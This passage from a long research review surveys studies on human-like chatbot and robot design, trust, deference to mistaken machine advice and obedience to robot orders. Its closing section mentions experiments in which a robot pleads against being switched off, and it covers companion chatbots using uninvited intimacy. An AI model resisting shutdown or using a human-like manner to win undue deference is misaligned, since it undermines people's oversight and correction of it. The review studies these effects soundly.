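A text chatbot has no face that could trigger the uncanny valley effect, but designers can make it seem more human through its name and manner. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of such design with 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food, and they knew they were talking to a machine.

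In the first study, 1,100 people across all ten countries rated how human the chatbot seemed without any special design. About 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it conscious to some degree. Ratings of human likeness averaged 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, compared with 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

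When participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Evidently, many people will tick a box about a machine's inner life but would not have brought up the subject themselves, which makes the figure for consciousness less striking.

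The second study was the experiment. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied two sets of features independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot:

| Set of features | More human-like | More machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A human emoji and a local name such as Alex, informal language, and replies of varying speed and length | A robot emoji, neutral language, and fast, consistent replies |
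| Sociability | Warmth, empathy, social follow-up questions, and a personality that adapts to the user | A factual tone that keeps to the task |

After the chat, participants played a trust game for real stakes, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give a partner, who may return a share of the gains or keep everything. The amount given is a behavioural measure of trust.

Participants rated the chatbot with both sets of human-like features 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. Each set alone added about 0.2 points. Participants also wrote more to the version with both sets (a standardised difference of 0.25). But they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both versions (a standardised difference of 0.002), and a further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2.

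Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people saw the human-like versions as no more capable. Those versions scored higher on seven of ten qualities, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness. People wrote more to a chatbot that made conversation, perhaps partly because it wrote more to them, but its small talk gave them no reason to think it more capable. In the first study, 76% of people said they would prefer a more human-like AI, so people can prefer a design without trusting it more.

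The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend, and more likely to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with human-like design but little warmth lowered all three measures. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who know human-like machines well, may notice sooner when something seems off. An informal tone from a stranger may also have seemed rude, since Japanese speakers mark politeness more explicitly than English speakers do.

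These national patterns are much weaker evidence than the overall result. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Comparing six outcomes for three human-like versions in six countries also takes 108 tests, and about five of those would look significant by chance. Even the rise in perceived human likeness was significant in only three of the six countries (Brazil, Germany and the United States), although the abstract describes it as reliable in all of them.

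All four versions ran on the same fluent model, which most people in the first study had found human-like without any added features. The experiment therefore shows that a name and a warmer manner add no trust to a chatbot that already converses well, but it can't show how much trust the fluent conversation itself creates. Nobody in the experiment asked the chatbot for advice that could have cost them money or harmed their health.

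### A financial adviser with a human face

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested human-like design in a setting with more at stake. In an online experiment, 1,256 people, most of them in the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. The chatbot had either a human photograph or a picture of a computer, was called either David or a numbered bot, and wrote in either a friendly or a procedural style. The experiment included all eight combinations.

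Participants then rated how human the adviser seemed, how risky its recommendation was, and how much they trusted it. The questionnaire measured cognitive trust, which is based on the adviser's competence and reliability, separately from affective trust, which is based on warmth and goodwill. Participants also rated their own knowledge of finance.

Human-like writing did the most to make the chatbot seem human, adding 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, at the edge of statistical significance, and the name added nothing. A chatbot with a human name and photograph but machine-like writing seemed no more human than the fully machine-like version. This fits the cross-country study, in which people judged human likeness mainly by how the conversation went.

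None of these features, alone or combined, significantly changed either kind of trust. However, participants who perceived the adviser as more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues based their account of risk on these correlations, so it concerns how human the adviser seemed to each participant, regardless of which version they were given.

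Their claim is that perceived humanness lowers perceived risk by way of cognitive trust. Among people of similar age, gender, education and income, each extra point of humanness went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust. Each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives the effect through trust:

0.218 × (−0.320) = −0.070

However, among people with equal cognitive trust, each extra point of humanness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. Adding this direct effect to the indirect effect through trust gives −0.070 + 0.154 = 0.084, so people who saw the adviser as more human thought its recommendation slightly riskier overall. Reani and colleagues suggest that emotional language may make financial advice seem less rigorous, or that a nearly human manner makes people uneasy.

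Financial knowledge changed the relative strength of the two routes. In the table, low and high knowledge mean one standard deviation below and above the average. The last row is the sum of the two effects, excluding a smaller one through affective trust.

| Change in perceived risk per extra point of humanness | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Through cognitive trust | −0.093 | −0.060 |
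| Direct | 0.042 | 0.161 |
| Sum | −0.051 | 0.101 |

For people who knew little about finance, the direct effect was not significant and the indirect effect through trust was stronger, so a more human adviser was associated with slightly lower perceived risk. For knowledgeable people, it was associated with higher perceived risk. In the results, the indirect effect among knowledgeable participants is also negative but weaker, although the abstract describes it as positive.

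If the pattern is causal, it is worrying, because people who know little about finance are also the least able to spot bad advice. But Reani and colleagues did not directly vary how human the adviser seemed, and participants rated everything in the same session. Someone who gives generous ratings may rate the adviser as both human and competent without one opinion causing the other. The experiment also did not vary the quality of the advice, so it can't show whether participants underestimated the risk.

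### Chatbots that act as companions

Human-like behaviour can reduce trust when it goes too far for the situation. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, expressing its own emotions or mentioning a sister. In others, the chatbot was neutral, dismissed the user's feelings or pointed out that it was an AI.

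In the first study, 628 Americans rated the conversations, and in the second, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria did. Companion-like behaviour lowered cognitive trust in both studies, by 0.13 and 0.04 points. It lowered affective trust by 0.06 and 0.03 points, although only the second drop was significant. The raters also liked the companion-like chatbots less and, in the larger study, found them less human-like.

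Chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user tended to have the largest effects, reducing both kinds of trust in both studies. Their instructions called for a romantic relationship, and in one example the chatbot answers a question with "my darling". In the American study, the drop in trust from companion-like behaviour as a whole was clear among women but not men, and cognitive trust also fell among older people.

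These drops are small, but the study may understate them because even its neutral chatbots were often warm. An automated check found validation in 57% of the conversations where the researchers had not asked for it.

The raters also read other people's conversations instead of talking to the chatbot themselves. They may well find it absurd that a chatbot called a stranger "darling" in reply to a factual question, even though someone who chose a companion app may welcome the word. The result therefore applies best to general-purpose chatbots that use intimate language uninvited. It doesn't show that people already attached to a chatbot trust it less.

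Human-like behaviour reduced trust, but in the American study people also had less cognitive trust in chatbots that drew attention to being an AI. People may prefer an assistant that answers the question and says little about itself, including about any romantic feelings or the fact that it is a machine.

### Body and voice

Studies of spoken assistants can compare the effects of a human-like appearance and a human-like voice, both of which text lacks. Haresamudram and colleagues showed 785 people a three-minute video in which a travel assistant called Otto helped a customer plan a holiday. Otto looked like either a plain loudspeaker or a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. It spoke with a basic computer voice, a more advanced AI-generated voice, a real human voice, or a human recording distorted to sound robotic.

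The main results leave out the distorted voice because some participants complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. With the other three voices, both body and voice changed how human Otto seemed, and voice mattered more. Compared with the basic computer voice, the AI-generated voice raised the rating by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and the human voice raised it by 0.41.

The body had a smaller effect, and participants unexpectedly rated the speaker about 0.1 points more human than the robot. With a plain speaker, listeners can imagine whoever the voice suggests, but a robot has a visibly mechanical face. That would fit the idea that mismatched features make a machine seem less human, though Haresamudram and colleagues did not find that the effect of the body depended on the voice.

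Neither body nor voice significantly changed trust. This was true for both of the questionnaire's trust measures, one suited to people (competence, benevolence and integrity) and one suited to technology (functionality, helpfulness and reliability). But the effect of voice on the technology measure only just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051), and it became significant when the researchers included the distorted voice. People may trust an assistant less if they struggle to understand it, which has more to do with usability than with human likeness.

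Otto planned the holiday successfully in every video, and Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that seeing the assistant succeed may have mattered more to viewers than its appearance and voice. Viewers also risked nothing by watching a customer's conversation, so the study offers little evidence about whether people would let Otto spend their own money.

### When does seeming human lead to trust?

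The robot meta-analyses and the newer chatbot experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the effect on trust depends on the size of the design change. In the financial adviser study, the fully human-like version scored 0.57 points higher on humanness than the fully machine-like one. If the correlation between humanness and cognitive trust were entirely causal, this difference would raise cognitive trust by 0.57 × 0.218, or about 0.12 points (0.14 standard deviations). With about 157 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed an effect that small.

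The cross-country study was larger and ruled out an effect of 0.2 on behaviour in the trust game. Together, the two studies are consistent with human-like chatbot design having a small effect on trust or none. A robot's face or movements can change its character far more than a name changes a chatbot's, which may be why Xu and colleagues found larger effects for those features.

Human likeness seems most likely to raise trust when people take it as a sign of ability. A robot whose gaze shows what it is working on gives its partner useful information, and a care robot that holds a natural conversation shows a skill its job requires, but a human name on a financial chatbot shows no such skill. When a design doesn't change how competent people think the system is, as in the cross-country study, there is little reason to expect more trust.

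The effect also depends on what else people can judge the machine by. A face had a clear effect in Mathur and Reichling's investment game, where participants knew nothing else about the robot. The quality of the advice mattered more than a human-like design in Kulms and Kopp's experiment, and bedside manner mattered more than an eerie face in the virtual consultation. A human-like design therefore probably has the most influence on people who can't judge the machine's work for themselves, such as first-time users and the novice investors in Reani and colleagues' study.

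## Do people overrule a human-like machine when it is wrong?

Most experiments on human-like design measure how much people trust a machine that works, but oversight depends on what people do when the machine is wrong. Researchers have made two opposite predictions about this. Human likeness may make people more forgiving, so that they keep trusting the machine after errors that would make them stop trusting a less human-like one. Or it may lead people to expect more, so that each error reduces their trust more.

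Both predictions concern tolerance, which means going along with a machine, or continuing to trust it, after noticing that it was wrong. Detection means noticing the error. A user who notices a share *d* of a machine's errors and goes along with a share *t* of those overrules a share *d*(1 − *t*) of all its errors.

Suppose someone using a plain machine notices 60% of its errors and goes along with a fifth of those, so they overrule 48% of all its errors. Suppose a lifelike face would hold their attention better, so they would notice 70% of the errors, but would also make contradicting the machine awkward, so they would go along with 40% of the errors they noticed. They would then overrule only 42% of all errors. A researcher who measured only how many errors people notice would count the face as an improvement.

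### Cushioning and raised expectations

The idea that human likeness limits the loss of trust comes from *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, participants took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect that de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The effect was larger when participants were more uncertain. When the advisers also behaved in human-like ways to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

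One possible reason is that people expect a computer to be right every time but allow another person a few mistakes. The advice in these experiments was getting worse, so calibrated trust should have fallen with it, although designers may welcome resilient trust. People who kept their trust were slower to correct their opinion of a failing adviser.

Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a study of BERT2, a humanoid robot assistant, in which people tended to trust an expressive, communicative robot more, even if it made mistakes. The study also suggested that users may lie to such a robot to avoid hurting its feelings. A trust questionnaire would not show that these users were tolerating errors out of politeness.

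The resilience of trust in human-like advisers has not been easy to reproduce. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, repeated the approach with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. A human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer each gave recommendations, whose reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined somewhat differently for the four advisers, but they found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

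A machine's apparent status may also matter. Gall and Stanton (2024, *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*) had 31 people play an air-traffic control game with artificial teammates of different military ranks. Players trusted human-like teammates of low rank more, as measured by whether players accepted their recommendations, and blamed them less when a shared task failed. Perhaps people forgive a junior colleague more readily than a senior one. If so, they may be less forgiving of a human-like machine in the role of an expert.

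The opposite prediction rests partly on people's dislike of betrayal. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust* argues that a failure feels worse when the system seems able to act on its own intentions. Users may feel let down by an AI companion that gives harmful advice in a way they wouldn't by a broken calculator. Human-like behaviour can also lead people to expect abilities that the machine lacks, which makes disappointment more likely.

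A larger drop in trust does not necessarily lead to more overruling. Suppose trust in a plain robot falls from 60 to 40 after an error, while trust in a charming one falls from 75 to 45. Trust in the charming robot fell further, as the raised-expectations hypothesis predicts, yet people still trust it more than the plain one. Researchers therefore need to compare both the size of the drop and the final level of trust.

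### Simulated drone strikes with hidden errors

Neither prediction applies if people don't know the machine has failed. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, created this situation in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Every image carried a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried.

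Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. In a scripted introduction, the robot said that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was the participant's. It could not process images, and it disagreed in half the trials regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants received no feedback on accuracy.

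To make the stakes feel real, Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that enemies who escaped would kill civilians, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing.

The first experiment involved 135 students and RoboThespian, a life-sized humanoid with an expressive face and moving arms. The robot was in the room for 66 of them, and the other 69 saw an animated version on a screen at the same height. Participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Their decisions about whether to fire went against their first identification in 61.9% of these cases.

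These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that participants gave up about 53% of their right answers and corrected about 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. This assumes their first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the others. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but they still lost more right answers than they gained because they started with many more right ones. The robot was wrong in about 72% of its disagreements, so participants would have done better to ignore it.

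Accuracy over the whole task fell by about nine percentage points rather than 18, because participants kept nearly all their answers in the half of the trials where the robot agreed. Agreement was also harmful, because it raised participants' confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale even though a robot that agrees at random provides no evidence that they were right.

Many participants probably saw nothing odd in the robot's behaviour, so it would be unfair to put all this down to gullibility. Someone who knows that they are right 72% of the time should be suspicious of a robot that disagrees half the time, since a good adviser would agree with them more often. But participants' average confidence in their first answers was only 55 out of 100, and someone who feels that they are guessing would expect any adviser, good or bad, to disagree about half the time.

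The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to participants' identifications, decisions to fire or confidence, although they rated the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86 out of 5). The results are too uncertain to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The task also differed from Bainbridge's, because RoboThespian offered a plausible second opinion rather than making an odd request to throw books away.

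The second experiment tested human likeness itself. Online, 423 Americans did the same task with one of three virtual agents:

| Agent | Looks and behaviour | Reversals when it disagreed |
|---|---|---:|
| Interactive humanoid | Human-like body, face and gestures, with spoken reactions to each choice | 67.9% |
| Interactive non-humanoid | A device with cameras, with the same spoken reactions | 68.9% |
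| Non-humanoid | The same device, which gave its verdicts in a text box | 65.1% |

Participants reversed their decisions significantly more often for either of the talking agents than for the one that used a text box. The difference between the most and least human-like agents was only 2.8 percentage points, or about one extra reversal in every 36 disagreements. Giving a talking agent a humanoid body did not increase reversals further. However, all three agents introduced the task aloud, so even the least human-like one was somewhat human-like, and an adviser that used only text might have had less influence.

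Across the three groups, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the agent disagreed, which is worse than guessing. These published averages are hard to reconcile with the finding that participants gave up right answers less readily than wrong ones. Accuracy would have fallen only to about 45% if participants had changed right and wrong answers at the same rate. The results are consistent only if first answers were much more accurate in the trials where the agent went on to disagree. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the three agents.

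In both experiments, people who thought the robot more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that participants trusted its competence and were not just obeying it. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and someone who has deferred to a robot several times has a motive to rate it as intelligent.

When the robot disagreed with them, participants were somewhat less likely to change an identification from civilian to enemy, which favoured killing, than from enemy to civilian. None were trained drone operators, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the memory task to resemble real target identification, so the exact rates should not carry over to military practice.

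### A charming robot that makes obvious mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, made a robot's errors easy to notice. Fifty young men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot, Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. With half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. With the others, it stayed motionless and gave no such signals, but otherwise drew on the same script.

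In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each participant had three interactions with Pepper, starting with four minutes of small talk. Participants then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one they had not chosen. They also ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could revise the ranking.

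The first two interactions went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted people, asked them to repeat themselves, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical arguments. Reported trust dropped sharply for both versions. A score for Pepper's influence, based on how often participants changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*.

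The expressive and motionless robots differed most clearly in how participants' brains responded. A forehead sensor tracked oxygen levels in two regions at the front of the brain, one that helps monitor uncertainty and broken norms and another that helps people work out what someone else intends. When the expressive robot made errors, activity in both regions rose and became more closely linked. Topoglu and colleagues found no such pattern with the motionless robot.

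Oxytocin, a hormone that researchers associate with bonding, rose in people's saliva when either robot made errors. With the expressive robot, people with higher oxytocin trusted it less and followed its suggestions less. Topoglu and colleagues therefore interpret the hormone as a sign of vigilance here. In exploratory analyses, closer coupling between the two brain regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence from the robot. This pattern appeared only with the expressive robot.

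These results fit the idea that people treat a lifelike robot's mistakes as bad manners and a motionless robot's as glitches. They are weaker evidence that the lifelike robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* claims that trust in the expressive version fell faster and further. But some of the researchers are more cautious in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). They write that errors damaged both trust in the robot and its influence, whether or not it was expressive, and that the difference expressiveness made was in the brain's response.

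The study offers indirect evidence of a behavioural difference, since trust predicted participants' later decisions only when the robot was expressive. But with about 25 men in each group, a link could easily be statistically significant in one group and not the other by chance. The errors also came at the end of a long session, when people may have been tired of Pepper's opinions. Topoglu and colleagues checked this with analyses that included a different order of sessions, and found small but consistent support for their account.

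Participants sensibly stopped taking advice from either version of the robot when it gave bad reasons. But the tasks were matters of judgement or taste, so a participant who ignored Pepper's view of a painting was not correcting a factual error.

It is also unclear whether expressiveness helped anyone detect mistakes. *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026) concludes that expressiveness keeps people vigilant and makes errors easier to notice. But almost anyone would notice a robot interrupting them, and the extra brain activity may reflect the effort of coping with an awkward partner. A better test would use subtle errors and count how many people reported them.

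De Visser, who led the 2016 research on trust resilience, also co-wrote the Pepper study. In Drexel's account, de Visser warns that "expressiveness raises a bar the robot then fails to clear". He and his colleagues now think it is wrong to assume that lifelike robots keep their reputation when they make mistakes.

### The evacuation robot without a human form

Obvious errors do not always stop people from following a machine, even one that looks nothing like a person. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided volunteers to a conference room before a staged fire. In some sessions it first entered the wrong room and drove around in circles. While the volunteers filled in a survey, artificial smoke in the hallway set off an alarm.

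When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half of them had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. Robinette and colleagues also tried variations with 16 others. In some of these, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. R&D World reports that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit.

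Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) identifies the robot as a customised Pioneer P3-AT, which is a wheeled platform, not a humanoid. It had red lights, white "arms" for pointing and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. People can evidently overtrust a machine that has no face or human body. The sign and lights gave this one an official role, and Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) suggests that people under time pressure may have seen it as an authority figure.

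Form may still make a difference. The experiment had no humanoid robot for comparison, and because everyone followed the plain robot, a human-like one couldn't have attracted more followers. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) describe the effect of human likeness on evacuees as still speculative. They planned to compare the humanoid RoboThespian with a much plainer robot in a virtual fire and a virtual shooting.

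The timing of an error mattered more than whether people had seen one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers could deter people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. In one variation, the robot directed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo Australia reports that two squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit.

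All six later said that they would not trust the robot again, yet only two had acted on their doubts in time. The other four seem to have noticed the robot's error and tolerated it, since a dark, obstructed room is hard to mistake for a way out. The people who followed the robot to the back exit are harder to judge, because they could have assumed that it knew where the fire was, which would have made avoiding the marked doorway sensible.

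Participants may also have guessed that there was no real danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. Other people's behaviour can also make someone less likely to follow a robot. In a simulated evacuation described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people tended to go with the crowd when it moved in a different direction from the robot's. They became more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

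### Three months with a robot adviser

Brief experiments do not show whether people learn to overrule a machine as they get to know it. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets over a three-month course. An adviser helped each cadet with command exercises by gathering intelligence and checking targets. The adviser was Furhat, a robot head with a human-like face, for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

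The cadets then faced a dilemma about a hypothetical war. They had five options, ranging from saving all the civilians while six million soldiers died to saving all the soldiers while four million civilians died. After they first chose, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. The advice changed the choices of 48.8% of the cadets with a robot adviser and 47.6% of those with a human one.

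The adviser then gave the opposite recommendation, to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original answer. Several cadets in the robot group wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, but the group changed their answers about as often as cadets with a human adviser.

The similar percentages don't show that robots and people are equally persuasive, because with groups this small the true difference could be about 25 percentage points either way. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

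The study also cannot show whether people overrule a mistaken robot, because the dilemma had no factually wrong answer. It does provide evidence that a robot can influence grave decisions after people have known it for months, when its novelty should have faded, but most of that influence lasted only until the next piece of advice. Tossell and colleagues compared the robot with a person, not with a plainer machine, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of human-like design.

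### Human-like cues that help people catch errors

A human-like feature can help people detect a machine's errors if it signals when the machine is likely to be wrong. Carter, Loft and Visser separated this kind of cue from mere resemblance to a person in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023). They had 98 students identify 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope. A system called SAM advised the students on each ship's type and heading, and the students could accept its advice or enter their own answer.

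SAM was always right in clear conditions, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, so it was right half the time overall. It appeared to some students as a camera lens and to others as a humanoid face. Fifty online workers had picked this face from ten options as the most competent and trustworthy looking, so if a face could affect trust through looks alone, this one should have.

Carter and colleagues also gave SAM three ways of speaking. The first was a monotone, and the second had human-like rises and falls in pitch at random. In the third, SAM's pitch fell when it was right and rose, as it does in a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

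The face made SAM seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust, on students' confidence in the advice they accepted, or on how accurately they chose when to use it. Random changes in pitch also made SAM seem more human but did not help. Only the informative voice improved all three results. People already know what a hesitant tone means, so they could use it as a warning without training.

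The voice was an unrealistically good warning because it marked all of SAM's errors and never gave a false alarm. Real systems can rarely detect their own errors so accurately. If a system sounded certain while making a mistake, the same human-like voice could lead people to dismiss a justified doubt. The experiment therefore supports giving a machine an uncertain tone only when it can estimate its own uncertainty reasonably accurately.

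### Can both predictions be right?

A human-like machine could lose less trust after an error in some conditions and more in others, where its likeness has raised expectations. The loss is most plausibly smaller when errors are occasional or ambiguous, because users who can't tell whether the machine or their own memory is at fault may give it the benefit of the doubt. De Visser and colleagues found that trust was more resilient under greater uncertainty. Raised expectations should matter more when an error is obvious and breaks a social rule that the machine's manner has led people to expect it to follow.

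In the drone experiments, people neither forgave nor resented the machine's errors, because they never learned of them. They followed bad advice because they doubted themselves and assumed the machine was competent, and human-like speech increased their deference only slightly. Hidden errors may be the most worrying case for oversight, because nothing prompts people to correct their trust.

People saw the evacuation robot make mistakes and still followed it, while Pepper lost most of its influence after obvious errors, so visibility alone can't explain all the results. Pepper's errors were in the advice that participants were weighing, without danger or time pressure. The evacuation robot's earlier errors were in a different task, and people then had to decide quickly in a smoke-filled building. An error seems to reduce reliance most when it bears directly on the decision at hand and the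 person has time and a clear alternative.

The evidence for either effect of human likeness remains thin. Hapsari and colleagues found little sign that it softens people's reaction to errors, and people's stronger reaction to an expressive robot's errors shows up more clearly in brain and hormone measurements than in what they did. Both effects may also be short-lived, because Carter and colleagues expect a human-like appearance to raise expectations only until users learn from experience when the machine fails.

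None of these experiments varied both the machine's form and the visibility of its errors. In a direct test, researchers would give one group faulty advice from a human-like machine and another group the same advice from a plain one, and tell only half of each group when the advice was wrong. They would also have to ask participants which advice they thought was wrong before letting them accept or reject any, to distinguish people who missed an error from those who noticed it but accepted the advice anyway.

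## Will people refuse a robot's orders or switch it off?

People can silently ignore a machine's advice, but to refuse its orders or switch it off they have to openly act against it, perhaps while it argues. In experiments on orders, between about 40% and 90% of participants did everything a robot told them to. In experiments on shutdown, most people switched the robot off, although in two of the experiments about a third left it on when it pleaded with them.

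Much of the research on obeying orders follows Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, and urged them on with set phrases when they hesitated. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know that. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants continued to the maximum voltage.

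### Renaming files for a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants had to change the extensions of computer files from "jpg" to "png" by hand. The first batch had 10 files, and later ones had 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, but participants did not know how many batches there would be. Some took instructions from a 27-year-old man in a lab coat, and others from a small humanoid Nao robot called Jim. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but the researchers described it to participants as highly advanced AI.

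When participants wanted to stop, the man or the robot used a fixed series of prods, modelled on Milgram's, to urge them to continue. The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant objected five times. According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers told participants twice that they could quit at any time.

When the robot gave the orders, 46% of participants worked for the full 80 minutes, compared with 86% when the man gave them. UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014) quotes the researchers as saying that some people argued with the robot or tried to avoid the task, but obeyed anyway, often reluctantly.

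More than half of the participants defied the robot, compared with 14% who defied the man. These figures don't support IEEE Spectrum's conclusion that people would probably obey a robot boss nearly as predictably as a human one. A technical report on the experiment, *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), concludes that people were less obedient to this particular robot than to a human. Still, the small, friendly-looking machine had a striking amount of influence over people who had said they wanted to stop.

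In a follow-up, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, compared robots of different forms on the same task:

| Experimenter | Participants who obeyed to the end |
|---|---:|
| Human | 86% |
| Computer server with lights and sound | 50% |
| Nao | 46% |
| Roomba, a disc-shaped robot | 38% |

They found no effect of form, and suggest that a robot's perceived authority may matter more. They also found no effect of whether participants thought the robot was autonomous or remotely controlled. But the groups were small, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect of form. An earlier report on the robot comparisons, from 2015, had 32 participants in all, so one person's decision could shift the figure for one robot by about ten percentage points.

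Other evidence also suggests that a human-like body adds little authority. Haring et al. (2021) had people search for hostile targets in blurry radar images, and had a coach urge them to continue when they wanted to stop. Civilians went on for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 with a robot. Military cadets went on for 27.6 minutes with a human and between 7.8 and 11.4 with the robots. In a 2019 report by the same group, people went on for slightly less time with the more human-like robot than with the plainer one (9.7 minutes against 11.4).

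### The Polish experiments

Maj, Grzyb, Doliński and Franjo (2025) repeated the file-renaming task at SWPS University in Poland with the humanoid robot Pepper. The robot or a human supervisor prodded participants who paused for more than ten seconds or otherwise showed reluctance. Obedience was 63% with the robot and 75% with the human, a much smaller gap than in Manitoba.

The two groups differed more in how hard they worked. People renamed an average of 224 files for the robot, 37% fewer than the 355 they renamed for the human. They took an average of 82 seconds per file with the robot and 23 seconds with the human. The 82-second average can't describe a typical participant, because renaming 224 files at that pace would take more than five hours. A few extremely slow people probably raised the average.

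Counting refusals misses people who resist by working slowly. Young and Cormier (2014), in *Can robots be managers, too?*, suggest that robots may eventually take on some of managers' simpler tasks. If they do, the Polish results suggest that their staff might stay on the job but get little done.

*Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a version of Milgram's obedience experiment in which either a professor or a robot told participants to press ten buttons in turn, each supposedly giving a stronger shock to someone in the next room. For ethical reasons, the procedure stopped at 150 volts, a third of Milgram's maximum. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor did so at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both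 did so at the eighth.

The two rates were identical, but with groups this small the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points. The procedure may also be so easy to complete that it can't reveal a difference. In a later experiment with a human authority, 90% of people in the standard condition again pressed all ten buttons (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*). When nearly everyone obeys, a robot can match a professor even if it would not have the same authority in a longer or harder task. The longer Manitoba task gave people 80 minutes to get bored and decide that they had done enough.

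### Did people obey the robot or the university?

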